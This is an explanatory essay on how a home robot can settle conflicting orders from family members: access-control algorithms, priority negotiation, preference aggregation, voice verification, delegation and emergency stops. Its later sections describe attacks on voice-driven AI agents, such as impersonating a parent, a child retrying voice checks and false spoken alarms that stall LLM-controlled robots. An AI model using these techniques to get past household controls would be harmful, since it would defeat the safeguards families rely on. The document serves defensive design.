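If the household ranks its members in a fixed order, the robot can follow the higher-ranked person regardless of who speaks first. Suppose Ana ranks above Ben, and she tells the robot to clear the plates while he tells it to leave them. The robot clears them, even if Ben repeats himself. The family can always predict what the robot will do, but it never follows Ben's instructions when they conflict with Ana's. A role hierarchy can't supply the ranking, because it only passes permissions from one role to another.

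### The XACML combining algorithms

Office systems face a related problem when several rules apply to one request and disagree. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard language for attribute-based policies, handles it with *combining algorithms*, which turn several decisions into one. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list four standard ones: deny-overrides, permit-overrides, first-applicable and only-one-applicable. They also wrote formal definitions, because people can misread the standard's English descriptions.

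Under deny-overrides, a single Deny outweighs any number of Permits, according to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm*. Permit-overrides does the reverse. First-applicable returns the decision of the first matching rule in the list.

All of these algorithms combine decisions about a single request. Ana's request to clear the table matches the rule for parents and gets a Permit. Ben's request to leave it also gets a Permit. No algorithm has a Deny to work with, so none of them detects a disagreement. XACML helps only if the robot stores Ben's "leave it" as a prohibition:

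deny if *a* = clear and *t* = dinner table, until someone lifts this rule

Ana's request now matches two rules, one that permits it and one that prohibits it, and the combining algorithm determines which one applies. The robot also has to check the policy again before each plate, because if it checked only at 19:30, Ben's later prohibition would have no effect.

The table shows what happens to the remaining plates under each rule, provided that neither parent repeats the instruction.

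| Precedence rule | Ana speaks first | Ben speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Last command wins | Plates stay | Plates go |
| First command holds until released | Plates go | Plates stay |
| Fixed rank, Ana above Ben | Plates go | Plates go |
| Deny-overrides | Plates stay | Plates stay |
| Permit-overrides | Plates go | Plates go |
| First-applicable, prohibitions listed first | Plates stay | Plates stay |
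| First-applicable, permissions listed first | Plates go | Plates go |

Permit-overrides makes prohibitions useless here, because the standing permission for parents overrides anything Ben says. Deny-overrides is more useful, particularly for FRONT DOOR, because Ana can state her temporary ban once instead of attaching it to every rule it should restrict, as she had to when the rules were joined by "or". If she wants to get in with the shopping, she can use first-applicable instead and list an exception for herself above the ban.

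The drawback of deny-overrides is that anyone who can create a prohibition has a veto. Ana's role table lets five people decide whether the robot clears the table or leaves it. Suppose Ana asks for a clear table, and each of the other four independently has a 10% chance of objecting. The chance that the robot clears the table is then only 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If only Ben could object, it would be 90%.

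Forbidding an action therefore needs its own permission, separate from the permission to request it. Ana could let Cal and Sam ask the robot to clear the table without letting them forbid it. She also has to decide who may lift a prohibition. If only Ben can lift his own, it stays in force until he remembers to lift it. If Ana can lift it too, she will do so as soon as he speaks, and the robot will again follow the last command. The separate permission prevents a veto by the babysitter but doesn't resolve a conflict between two parents who both hold it.

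The only-one-applicable algorithm describes DINNER TABLE most accurately. It returns "Indeterminate" if more than one policy applies, according to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*. It works only on whole policies, so the robot would have to store each parent's instructions as a separate policy. The robot could then treat "Indeterminate" as a signal to ask the parents.

The sample policy in WSO2's *Introduction to XACML 3.0 Policies* specifies the algorithm in its opening tag, so the person who writes the policy, Ana in the test household, chooses how to resolve disagreements.

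### Priorities and negotiation in Kratos

*KRATOS* uses rank for some conflicts and negotiation for others. Sikder, Babun and colleagues, in *Who's Controlling My Device?*, extended the system in 2022 to homes with devices from several makers, and named the new version Kratos+. It works in five steps:

1. People enter clauses in an app. Each clause gives the users, the devices, the conditions and an action, which is either "demand" or "restrict". Alice might demand a temperature of 60–70°F, or restrict her son's use of the coffee machine.
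2. Each user has a priority number, and 0 is the highest priority. The owner has 0. Existing users can add newcomers at their own level or below.
3. The system looks for clauses that affect the same user and device. Two demands are in *soft conflict* if their conditions overlap and in *hard conflict* if they don't. A *restriction conflict* arises when someone demands what another person's clause restricts.
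4. The system compares the priorities of the two people and settles or negotiates the conflict.
5. It converts the result into attribute-based rules and enforces them in the apps, or at the hub or router.

The thermostat examples below show the fourth step. Alice wants 60–70°F throughout.

| Bob wants | Alice has higher priority | Alice and Bob are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 75–80°F (hard conflict) | The system sets 60–70 | The system proposes an average, 67–75. If either refuses, a higher-level user or administrator decides |
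| 65–75°F (soft conflict) | The system sets 60–70, then offers Alice the overlap, 65–70 | The system sets 65–70 |

A restriction by a higher-priority user stands, and the system notifies the restricted person. For hard conflicts between users of unequal priority, the published Kratos formula selects the clause written by the user with the larger priority value. Larger values mean lower priority, so anyone who implements the formula literally would let a child overrule a parent. The examples and the explanation of the formula instead favor the higher-priority user.

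The thermostat can be set between the two requested temperatures, but the proposed average isn't much of a compromise, because anything from 70 to 75°F is too warm for Alice and too cold for Bob. For devices that are only on or off, the formula uses a majority vote instead of an average.

DINNER TABLE is closer to the on-or-off case, and Kratos gives both parents priority 0. If only Ana and Ben vote, they tie. If the whole household votes, Cal may have to decide between his parents. The system can't refer the dispute to someone with higher priority, because no one ranks above 0. Referring it to the administrator would mean that Ana decides a dispute she is part of.

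Rank is easier to defend between a parent and a child, but the order can still be arbitrary. The 2020 implementation ranked guests above children, and the 2022 implementation reversed that order. If Ana registered Sam as a guest, Sam would overrule Cal in the older version and be overruled by Cal in the newer one.

### How well Kratos worked

To test Kratos+, Sikder and colleagues recruited 43 smart-home users, divided them into 14 groups and had them choose household roles and write policies. The results by scenario cover 247 sets of policies, with 74 hard conflicts, 97 soft conflicts and 39 restriction conflicts, though the paper's abstract gives different totals. The system handled every set successfully, taking 0.2 to 1.2 seconds on average, depending on the scenario. It also detected all 50 staged attempts at misuse, such as a new user changing the code of a smart lock.

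Success here means that the system produced a policy by its own rules and enforced it, which is a useful engineering result but doesn't show that the rules are fair. The timings also seem to exclude the time users take to respond. With 30 policies, negotiating hard conflicts took an average of 1.21 seconds, which is too short for two users to read a notification and agree on a temperature.

In a separate usability study, 97.7% of 43 participants were satisfied with the system's decisions on demands. They tried out prepared conflicts, some of them in pairs, and didn't have to live with the resulting temperature. People may be less satisfied when the system decides against them in a real dispute at home.

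The researchers' earlier survey of 72 people gives a better idea of which rules families might accept. If a lower-priority person's policy conflicted with a higher-priority person's, 45.8% wanted the system to reject the lower-priority policy, and 34.7% wanted it to ask the higher-priority person whether they would adjust theirs. Kratos+ asks in soft conflicts but not in hard ones, so less than half the respondents supported its rule for hard conflicts.

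When two people had equal priority, 75% of survey respondents favoured automated negotiation. Respondents also considered a case in which someone with the same priority as the owner introduces a conflicting policy on behalf of a low-priority member, much as Ben might ask for something on Dee's behalf. In that case, 54.2% wanted the two equals to negotiate, while 30.6% wanted the system to reject the new policy. Many respondents evidently didn't think the owner should always win.

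### Adding up preferences

Most of these precedence rules ignore how much the outcome matters to each person. Ana may only mildly prefer a clear table, while Ben may be halfway through sorting his tax receipts on it. A robot could take this into account by giving each outcome *o* a score:

*W*(*o*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*o*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*o*) + … + *wₙuₙ*(*o*)

Here *uᵢ*(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o* to person *i*, a number measuring how much they want it, and *wᵢ* is the weight the robot gives that person. The robot chooses the outcome with the highest score.

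| Outcome | Utility to Ana | Utility to Ben | Score with equal weights | Score if Ana counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Leave everything | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Take the plates, leave the receipts | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The third outcome is best with either set of weights, and none of the rules based on time or rank would have produced it. If the robot considers only the first two outcomes, it leaves the table alone when Ana and Ben have equal weight and clears it when Ana's weight is more than 5/3 of Ben's.

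If Ana sets those weights as administrator, she can give herself enough weight to win. If the manufacturer sets them, every family gets the same weights, though families differ on what the weights should be. Even equal weights can favor one person, because their effect depends on the units used to measure each person's utilities. Doubling all of Ben's utilities has the same effect as doubling his weight, and there is no natural unit for comparing his irritation with Ana's.

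One remedy is to scale everyone's utilities to the same total, which is 1 in one of the models in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020). If "clear" and "leave" are the only options, Ana's utilities become 1 and 0, and Ben's become 0 and 1. Each outcome then scores 1, and the robot is back to a tie because the scaling has removed the information that Ben cares more.

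### When people misstate what they want

The robot also has to learn the utilities from people who know that their answers will affect the result. In an *assistance game*, a robot acts for a person whose preferences it has to infer. Fickinger and colleagues extend this to several people. In their basic version, each person demonstrates what they want, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, while each person tries to maximise only their own.

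They call a method *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Applying a 1973 theorem by Allan Gibbard, they show that when the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, only two kinds of deterministic method are straightforward:

- The method allows only two possible outcomes.
- One person chooses the outcome, as a dictator.

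DINNER TABLE as first described has two outcomes, so the robot can use a rule that isn't a dictatorship. It could count votes and leave the plates if there is a tie. Neither parent would gain by voting for the outcome they don't want. But Ana and Ben will tie whenever they disagree, so this method gives Ben a veto. Even with two outcomes, the parents can still manipulate the weighted sum by exaggerating. Ana can win by reporting a utility of 6 instead of 3, and Ben can answer with 10.

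The weighted sum is attractive because it lets the robot compromise by taking only the plates. That compromise adds a third outcome, and with three outcomes, every deterministic method except dictatorship can give someone a reason to misstate their preferences.

A second paper that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), worked out how a person would manipulate a robot that learns from averaged demonstrations. The person exaggerates their likes or dislikes just enough to pull the average to where they want it. The paper's algorithm finds the best such demonstration quickly, so people can't count on the difficulty of the calculation to prevent manipulation.

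The same trick would work on the average that Kratos proposes between equals. If Alice asks for 60–70°F and Bob wants 75–80°F, Bob can ask for exactly 90°F. The average of the lower limits is then (60 + 90)/2 = 75 and the average of the upper limits is (70 + 90)/2 = 80, so Kratos would propose the range Bob wanted. Alice can protect herself by refusing the proposal.

People become more honest when their demonstrations affect them directly. Let β be the weight a person gives to the direct result of their own demonstration, relative to the result of the robot's later action. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than *M*, the paper proves that every method is straightforward when β > *M*. In the simplest case, a person who gives a false demonstration loses at least one unit of direct reward, which is weighted by β, and gains at most *M* units from the robot's later action.

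With three voters, three options and a plurality vote, a third of the possible preferences give someone a reason to vote strategically when β = 0, compared with only a ninth when β = 1.

Saying "leave it" takes Ben no effort, so his words are weak evidence of how much he cares. What he and Ana do on evenings when the robot is charging may be better evidence. If Ana clears the table herself straight after dinner, she is probably not exaggerating. But people's choices show only which outcome they like best. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person's utilities for three options are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it when acting alone.

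These results assume people are selfish, and couples mostly aren't. Ana and Ben can also hear each other's claims, and Ben would soon object if Ana called every dirty plate an emergency. The theorems are more worrying for housemates who barely speak, or for a family whose members all send the robot private requests by phone.

### Arbitrary tie-breaks

If the robot can't compare the two parents' claims, it could use a rule that doesn't require comparing them. *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) describes a system of cooperating language models that plans around the preferences of several people. In one scenario, involving a care robot with several residents, the system was prompted to serve residents in alphabetical order of name when their requests overlapped.

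In the test household, Ana would beat Ben, Ben would beat Cal, and Sam would lose to everyone. The rule is as rigid as a fixed rank and has less justification. A coin toss would at least share the wins over time. If the toss chose who decides, the winner would also have no reason to misstate their preference. Taking turns shares the wins more evenly than a coin toss, but Ben could start a trivial conflict to use up Ana's turn.

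A fixed rule, even an alphabetical one, is at least consistent. Twelve people tried MAP, each in two of its three scenarios, and seven reported failures such as missed preferences or inconsistent resolutions. One complained that the system sometimes favoured them and sometimes their roommate, and said, "This unpredictability makes it hard to work with or plan around." The housemates in that scenario were supposed to settle conflicts by discussion, and the published prompt gives the model no rule for breaking a tie between them.

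MAP's office scenario uses a more sensible rule, which ranks purposes instead of people. Client consultations get the meeting room before team meetings, and team meetings before brainstorming sessions. At home, finishing a meal could rank above tidying up, whoever is eating. This would settle DINNER TABLE if Ben still had food on his plate, but not if he wanted the table for receipts and Ana wanted it for a jigsaw.

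### Preferring what the robot can undo

Another rule is to choose the action the robot can more easily reverse. Under this rule, the robot should leave everything where it is, because it can still clear the table at 20:00. If it clears the table now, it can bring back the plates, but it can't recover the food it has scraped into the bin or restore the order in which Ben had laid out his receipts.

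The rule works well when one mistake is much worse than the other. In FRONT DOOR, the robot can open a closed door later but can't undo whatever happens to Dee outside. In DINNER TABLE, the difference may be small. If only empty plates are on the table, putting them back takes about as long as clearing them, and the rule doesn't clearly determine which instruction to follow.

Like a rule that both parents must agree, a rule that favours the more reversible action tends to favour Ben, because doing nothing is usually easier to reverse. But waiting isn't always reversible. Milk left on the table goes off, and if Ana's guests arrive at 20:00, a clear table at 20:30 is no use to her. Reversibility is therefore a better guide to what the robot should do while people decide than to whose instruction it should finally follow.

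### Pausing to ask

If the robot stops and asks both parents, they may settle the matter in a few seconds. Their answer would also have more authority than any choice the robot could calculate. Asking can also reveal a compromise, because "clear the table" and "leave it" don't specify which objects matter. Ana may only want the plates gone, and Ben may only want his receipts left alone.

Some conflicts exist only because one person doesn't know what the other has said. Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who wants the kitchen counter left untouched because of fresh caulk, while another family member asks the robot to put the groceries there. The robot doesn't need a precedence rule for this, because it can mention the caulk and the second person will probably choose another place.

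Asking has drawbacks, though. In the Kratos+ survey, 72.2% of respondents wanted negotiation between equals to need as little interaction as possible. Ana may be in the shower when the robot asks, or the couple may still disagree after being asked. While the robot waits, the plates stay on the table, so Ben gets what he wants by not answering. The robot needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out.

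### Robots interrupted by a second person

Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *COMMET*, studied household robots whose tasks other people disrupt. In one of their four types of conflict, a second person tries to command or interact with a robot that is already working for someone else. The robot has four possible responses:

- ignore the second person and carry on
- pause and talk to them
- switch to the new person or task
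- inform the original user and wait for instructions

COMMET chooses among these using the original user's stored preferences. Before using the robot, that user looks at 20 conflict scenarios, five of each type, and gives a preferred response and an urgency level for each scenario. When a conflict occurs, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarises the user's answers to scenarios of the same type and picks a response.

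This lets the robot adapt to one person, but it assumes that the robot has one user and that everyone else is a disturbance. If Ana gave the first instruction, her preferences determine whether the robot follows Ben's. The robot continues with the first command if she chose "ignore" in the scenarios, and follows the most recent one if she chose "switch". Under COMMET, Ben has a say in which rule applies to him only if he speaks first.

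The robot must also notice the conflict. The researchers collected 1,759 samples, most of them from recordings in which a person played the robot, and tested the system on samples they had held back.

| System | Correct overall | Correct when there was a conflict | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 50.0% | 5.0 seconds |
| COMMET, larger version | 87.3% | 77.2% | 1.8 seconds |

These figures combine all four types of conflict, including blocked sinks and missing objects, so they don't show how often the robot would notice Ben. But an error in almost a quarter of conflicts is a lot, because the robot can't apply any precedence rule until it has detected the conflict. Newer models may do much better than GPT-4o.

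A robot can also mistake unrelated speech for a conflicting instruction. COMMET compares overheard speech with stored examples of people interrupting a robot, and treats a close enough match as a conflict without further analysis, so it could react to someone telling a dog to "leave it". The researchers included unrelated conversation in their data for this reason, and the larger version of COMMET was right in 95% of the cases without a conflict.

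Li and colleagues also designed an interface where users can rate the responses that GPT-4o picks, but they report no ratings. Their results are therefore better evidence for conflict detection than for the choice of what to do next.

### A procedure for the dinner table

No single precedence rule handles DINNER TABLE well, but several of them work better in sequence:

1. When Ben says "leave it", the robot puts down the plate it is holding and stops.
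2. It tells him, "Ana asked me to clear the table." If he didn't know and doesn't mind, it carries on.
3. If he does mind, it asks both parents what has to go and what has to stay, and does whatever they agree on.
4. If they still disagree, it leaves the rest of the table alone until a time limit that they chose in advance, such as 20 minutes.
5. When the time runs out, the parent whose turn it is decides.

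On most evenings the robot would probably get no further than the third step. The fifth step is arbitrary, but it keeps Ben from winning every time by staying silent. Ana and Ben could shorten the time limit when guests are coming, and skip the procedure for Cal if they agree that parents overrule him about the table.

The procedure also needs protection from the administrator, Ana. It is part of the policy, which only she can change, so she could set the time limit to zero and give herself every turn. The robot should accept a change to these five steps only after Ben confirms it too, even though he can't change anything else in the policy.

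## Verifying who is speaking and on whose behalf

The dinner-table procedure works only if the robot correctly identifies Ben as the person who said "leave it", and it may have to do so from only a second or two of speech.

### How a robot recognises a voice

To *enrol*, each member of the household talks to the robot for about a minute. A neural network converts the recording into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for different recordings of the same person. The robot stores it as that person's voice profile. When someone gives an instruction, the robot computes a new embedding and scores its similarity to every profile. It picks the best match if that score reaches a threshold, and otherwise treats the speaker as unknown. *SpeakerLLM* (Nam, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score alone doesn't explain a rejection. If the robot doesn't match a speaker to Ruth's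 profile, the speaker may be someone else, or may be Ruth talking near a noisy kettle or in an echoing hall.

The robot can make two kinds of mistake. In a *false acceptance*, it takes the speaker for someone they are not. In a *false rejection*, it fails to recognise a person who has enrolled. *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) gives the usual formulas, for a threshold ε:

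- false acceptance rate = impostor attempts that score ε or more / all impostor attempts
- false rejection rate = genuine attempts that score below ε / all genuine attempts

Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Researchers usually report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. This figure measures how good a system is, but it doesn't show how often a particular robot would let Dee through, because the robot's maker can set a stricter threshold for the front door.

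*HyVox* (2026) presents a voice recogniser for a low-power chip and tests it on simulated households of strangers with similar accents. In households of six, it named the right member 98.0% of the time, but its equal error rate for telling members from guests was 9.3%. A larger system that used more energy scored 99.8% and 1.3% on the same measures. Guests are harder because the system must score a guest's voice below the threshold for all six profiles, whereas to name a member it only has to find the closest match. Each decision used nine seconds of speech, much more than "open the door" provides, and real relatives may sound more alike than strangers.

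### Short, distant and young voices

Speaker recognition is very accurate on long, clear recordings of adults. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites an equal error rate of 0.14% on a standard test. It also tests 18 publicly available systems on harder material, where even the best had an average equal error rate of about 10% across 11 kinds of condition. *Speaker Verification Under Real Classroom Conditions for English Speech* (Tabatabaee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from 18 mathematics classrooms, where pupils in grades 6 to 8 spoke near desk microphones. *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification* (Zheng, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) tests children of different ages reading from a script.

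| Speech | Equal error rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second long | 31–36%, average of 18 systems | Shangguan and colleagues |
| Three seconds long | 5–16%, average of 18 systems | Shangguan and colleagues |
| Heavy overlap with other voices | 18–30%, average of 18 systems | Shangguan and colleagues |
| Recorded at a distance | 15–18%, average of 18 systems | Shangguan and colleagues |
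| Classrooms | 20%, or 15% after training on classrooms | Tabatabaee and colleagues |
| Kindergarten children | 31%, or 9% after training on children | Zheng and colleagues |
| Grade 10 pupils | 6%, or 3% after training on children | Zheng and colleagues |

Training on children's voices raised the system's error rate for adults from 0.8% to 7.0%. Zheng and colleagues mostly avoided this by combining two networks, one for adults and one for children, and weighting them by how childlike the voice sounded. The combined system kept the 9% error rate for kindergarten children and had a 1.9% rate for adults.

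These tests compared children with others of the same age, so the 31% suggests how easily a robot might confuse Dee with a visiting classmate, not with Ana. FRONT DOOR depends more on telling a child from an adult. The classifier that does this was right for 99.6% of the children's recordings and 95.0% of the adults'. These figures may be too high, because the children's and adults' recordings came from different collections, and the classifier could have learned differences in how the recordings were made.

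### What happens when a child keeps trying

The chance of at least one voice-recognition error grows with repeated tries, as it did when the robot misjudged who was in the hall. If the robot mistakes Dee for an adult 2% of the time, independently on each try, and she asks it to open the front door 20 times, the chance that she succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Real tries aren't independent. If Dee's voice scores far below the threshold, all 20 tries will probably fail. If she finds a voice that scores just above the threshold, she can use that voice again tomorrow.

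The robot could limit the number of tries. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for online identity services, normally allow five failed biometric attempts in a row, then require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. With a 2% chance per try, Dee's chance of succeeding within five tries is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. At the minimum delay, the remaining 15 tries would take only seven and a half minutes longer. A later limit switches biometric recognition off until the person uses another method.

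The limit has to apply to the door instead of to Dee, because the robot hasn't identified who is trying. If Ana comes home after Dee's fifth failure, she has to wait too, or identify herself another way.

NIST requires a false acceptance rate of at most 1 in 10,000, which would cut Dee's chance of being wrongly accepted over 20 tries to 0.2%. It also requires a physical device alongside any biometric check, and rules out voice comparison. One of its general objections to biometrics is that measured error rates leave out deliberate impersonation. Another is that faces and voices aren't secret. Cal, for example, could record his mother on his phone. The NIST standard is a reasonable guide for the front door, but applying it to every request would make a home robot tiresome to use.

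### Certainty in proportion to harm

The robot can weigh the two possible mistakes as it did for Ruth's tablet. Let *r* be the probability that the speaker may not give the instruction, *H* the harm of acting for the wrong person and *C* the cost of refusing the right one. Acting is better than refusing when

*r* < *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If turning on a lamp for the wrong person is no worse than refusing the right one, the robot can act whenever *r*, the probability that the speaker is the wrong person, is below 1/2. If wrongly opening the front door is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly keeping it shut, *r* has to be below about 0.1%.

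Suppose Ana and Dee ask for the door equally often. The robot recognises Ana 90% of the time and mistakes Dee for her 2% of the time. Dee therefore made 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2%, of the requests the robot accepts as Ana's. That error rate is acceptable for the lamp but more than 20 times too high for the door. If the robot adds an independent check that Dee passes once in 100 tries, the rate falls to about 0.02%.

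| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | The speaker sounds like Ana | Recordings, imitation, background noise |
| Face | Someone who looks like Ana is in view | Ana may not be the one speaking, or the camera may see a photograph |
| Phone nearby | Ana's phone is in the room | Ana may have left it there |
| Approval on an unlocked phone | Someone who can unlock Ana's phone agreed | A child may know the passcode |
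| Typed PIN | Someone knows the number | A child may have watched Ana enter it |

If a user chooses a four-digit PIN at random and the robot allows ten tries, someone guessing has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Many people choose a birthday instead, which a child can guess much more easily.

A robot could therefore switch on lamps for anyone, require a voice match to play a film, and require a second kind of evidence to open an outside door. It could require Ana's phone or PIN to change the policy. When it can't tell whether Cal or Dee is speaking, it can still do anything both of them are allowed to request. It also needs a non-biometric method, as NIST requires, because the voice match may fail when Ruth is hoarse.

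*Homebot* (2026) describes a home assistant with optional voice recognition. It treats a voice match as only a "lightweight member signal", used to tell one person's preferences from another's. This is a sensible use of imperfect recognition, because a mistake might bring up the wrong person's schedule but wouldn't open a door.

### The speaker, the listener and the authority

Even perfect voice recognition doesn't establish whether the speaker is addressing the robot. Suppose Ana, who is allowed to have the robot open the front door, tells her sister on the phone, "Just open the front door, he'll be outside." The robot could identify her voice correctly and still be wrong to open the door, because she was talking to her sister.

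Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of security in AI agents that respond to sound, separate who spoke, whether they addressed the agent, and what they have authority to request. They write the decision in two steps. From a sound *x* in context *c*, the agent estimates the speaker *s* and the intended listener *d*. A policy *P* then decides on the requested operation *u*:

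(*s*, *d*) = *G*(*x*, *c*)

answer = *P*(*s*, *d*, *u*, *c*)

A security failure occurs when the policy allows an operation for the estimated speaker and listener but would have denied it for the real ones. This definition adds the intended listener to the inputs of the access decision function. In the phone call, the robot identifies the speaker correctly but mistakes the intended listener. When Dee turns to the robot and asks it to open the door, the robot may identify both correctly, and the policy still denies the request. If Ana reads the robot a neighbour's message, "Please open the door for the courier," she is speaking to it but may not be asking it to do anything.

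A wake word, such as the robot's name, helps to show that someone is addressing the robot, but it doesn't identify the speaker, since Dee can say it as well as Ana can. The survey found that researchers mostly develop defences for each part separately, and that the controls on an agent's actions rarely take the speaker or the intended listener into account. A robot built this way could recognise Dee at the microphone but then pass on "open the front door" without her name. The robot has to send her name with the request so that the enforcement point can check it against the policy.

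### "Mum said I could"

In ICE CREAM, Dee is talking to the robot and makes no attempt to pass for anyone else. Her own role doesn't let her have ice cream, so her request depends on Ana's authority. If Ana did say yes, she delegated a permission, and a robot could store it like this:

Ana → Dee: serve ice cream, one bowl, until 19:00 today, not to pass on

The entry has a scope, an expiry time and a ban on further delegation. In *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, Barka and Sandhu define similar limits for offices. Delegation can be temporary or permanent, and can cover all or only some of a role's permissions. In *single-step* delegation, the recipient can't pass the permission on, so Dee can't offer her friend a bowl on Ana's authority.

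Barka and Sandhu also distinguish delegations in which the giver keeps the permission from those in which the giver loses it for the duration. Ana could use the second kind to give Ben control of the dinner table until bedtime. The robot would then follow only his instructions about the table, although Ana could still take back control.

Zhang, Ahn and Chu (2003), in *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation*, let the administrator control who may delegate to whom:

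can_delegate(role, condition on the recipient, maximum depth)

The rule can_delegate(parent, young child, 1) lets either parent delegate a role to Dee, and the maximum depth of 1 stops her from delegating it further. The model delegates whole roles, so Ana would have to create a role containing only the ice cream permission. In a home, delegating the permission itself would be simpler.

*Revocation* is taking back a delegated permission. It can *cascade*, so that if Ana lets Sam decide about treats and Sam promises Dee a bowl, withdrawing Sam's permission also withdraws Dee's. The family also has to choose who may revoke a permission. If only the person who gave it can, Ben can't cancel Ana's promise when he finds Dee with a stomach ache. Allowing any parent to revoke it would let him cancel the promise at once, though Barka and Sandhu warn of "some friction between the original members"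 of the role.

### The confused deputy

The robot can reach the freezer whether or not Dee has permission. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the problem this creates. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. The operating system let the compiler write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to change that file even though the user didn't, so it overwrote the billing information.

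The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and couldn't specify which one it was using. A home robot is in the same position. It can open the freezer and operate the front-door lock because the family gave it those abilities. If it does whatever Dee asks, she can use the robot's authority as well as her own.

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a token that identifies a thing and gives its holder the right to use it. Under this scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and had none to give for the billing file. In the household, Ana's promise would create a token for one bowl of ice cream, and the robot would need that token to serve it. Saying "Mum said I could" invokes Ana's authority but doesn't supply the token. A token created on Ana's phone could also carry a digital signature. With or without a signature, the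 robot needs a separate record from Ana, however well its language model judges Dee's honesty.

### Asking Ana, serving it or refusing

If the robot has no record of the permission, Dee may still be telling the truth, since most parents won't use an app to record permission for a bowl of ice cream. The robot can ask Ana, refuse, or serve the ice cream and log Dee's claim.

Invented numbers can illustrate when each choice makes sense. Suppose 70% of Dee's claims are true. Refusing a request based on a true claim does 1 unit of harm. Acting on a false claim does 2 units if the robot serves ice cream and 1,000 if it opens the front door. Asking Ana does 0.5 units if she is free and 3 if she is in a meeting.

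| Dee's claim | Act and log | Refuse | Ask Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, Ana free | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Ice cream, Ana in a meeting | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Front door, Ana free | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Front door, Ana in a meeting | 300 | 0.7 | 3 |

Given these figures, the robot asks Ana when she is free. When she is busy, it serves the ice cream but keeps the door shut. An allergy would make a false claim about the ice cream more harmful, giving the robot more reason to withhold that too until it can ask her.

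The 70% will change if Dee notices that the sentence always works. Logging helps only if Ana reads the log and says something about it. The robot could also allow one unconfirmed treat a day, which would limit how much ice cream it gives out without confirmation.

When Dee says "Mum said I could", the robot should ask Ana about the exact request: "Dee would like a bowl of ice cream now. Is that all right?" Dee may be honestly reporting permission for something else. Ana may have said "after dinner", or said yes yesterday.

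If Ben is in the kitchen, the robot can ask him instead. He may not know what Ana said, but he is also a parent, so his yes is a new permission and the robot no longer needs to check Dee's claim. If the robot heard Ana refuse ten minutes ago, it should tell Ben that before asking him. Otherwise Dee could get around one parent's refusal by trying the other.

### Standing orders

Some instructions are meant to last after the speaker has left the room. Ana's ban on opening the front door should still hold while she is at work. Sam's instructions should expire when Sam stops working for the family. Suppose Sam tells the robot to open the front door every Thursday at 19:30 for the pizza, then leaves the job in March. If the robot stored only the time and the action, it would still open the door every Thursday in April, with nobody there.

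The robot should store who gave a standing order and in which role, then evaluate decide(Sam, open, front door, circumstances) again every Thursday. Zhang and colleagues call this *lazy* revocation. The system checks the whole chain of delegations when someone tries to use one, instead of searching for everything that depended on a role as soon as someone loses it. They note that removing every dependent permission immediately is difficult in large distributed systems. A household has so few delegations that either method would be fast enough, but checking at the time of use also catches a Thursday when Sam still has the job but is at home with flu.

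A robot with a language model may lose track of who gave an instruction when it condenses its memories. "Sam asked for the door to be opened on Thursdays" can become "The family has the door opened on Thursdays", which no longer ties the request to Sam. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a defence that stores the source of each memory separately from the condensed text and checks that source before a risky action. They add that researchers have hardly tested how stored speech comes to authorize later actions on a shared device.

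Cancelling every order when its author leaves would also cause harm. Ben may have set up the reminder for Ruth's tablet. If he moves out and Ana deletes his account, the weekly or daily check would fail and the reminder would disappear without anyone having decided to cancel it. Zhang and colleagues allow for this with non-cascading revocation, which lets the person who revokes a role take over the delegations that depended on it. When Ana deletes an account, the robot could list that person's standing orders and ask who, if anyone, will take over each one. Ruth should be able to take over her own reminder.

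### Stopping without authority

The robot should skip all these checks for STOP and obey it from anyone, without first working out who spoke or whether they were addressing it. A shouted "stop" may last half a second, and the 18 systems had error rates above 30% on speech that short. The visitor has no voice profile, and may be the only person who can see that the robot is about to back into Dee. A needless stop usually delays the robot by a few seconds, while ignoring a real warning could injure someone.

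False alarms could keep the robot from working. Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested this in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, using four AI models to control a simulated home robot. They tried several sets of written instructions meant to make the models less likely to treat spoken alarms as real. The instructions that reduced needless stops also reduced the models' responses to real hazards. In some cases the robot no longer halted but still lost time responding to the false alarm.

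Steinberg and Gal recommend but didn't test protection outside the language model, such as speaker verification or hardware interlocks. Speaker verification would suit a warehouse where every worker can enrol. In a home it would exclude visitors, so a separate stop detector connected directly to the enforcement point seems better, along with a physical button and contact sensors. The family would have to put up with some false alarms.

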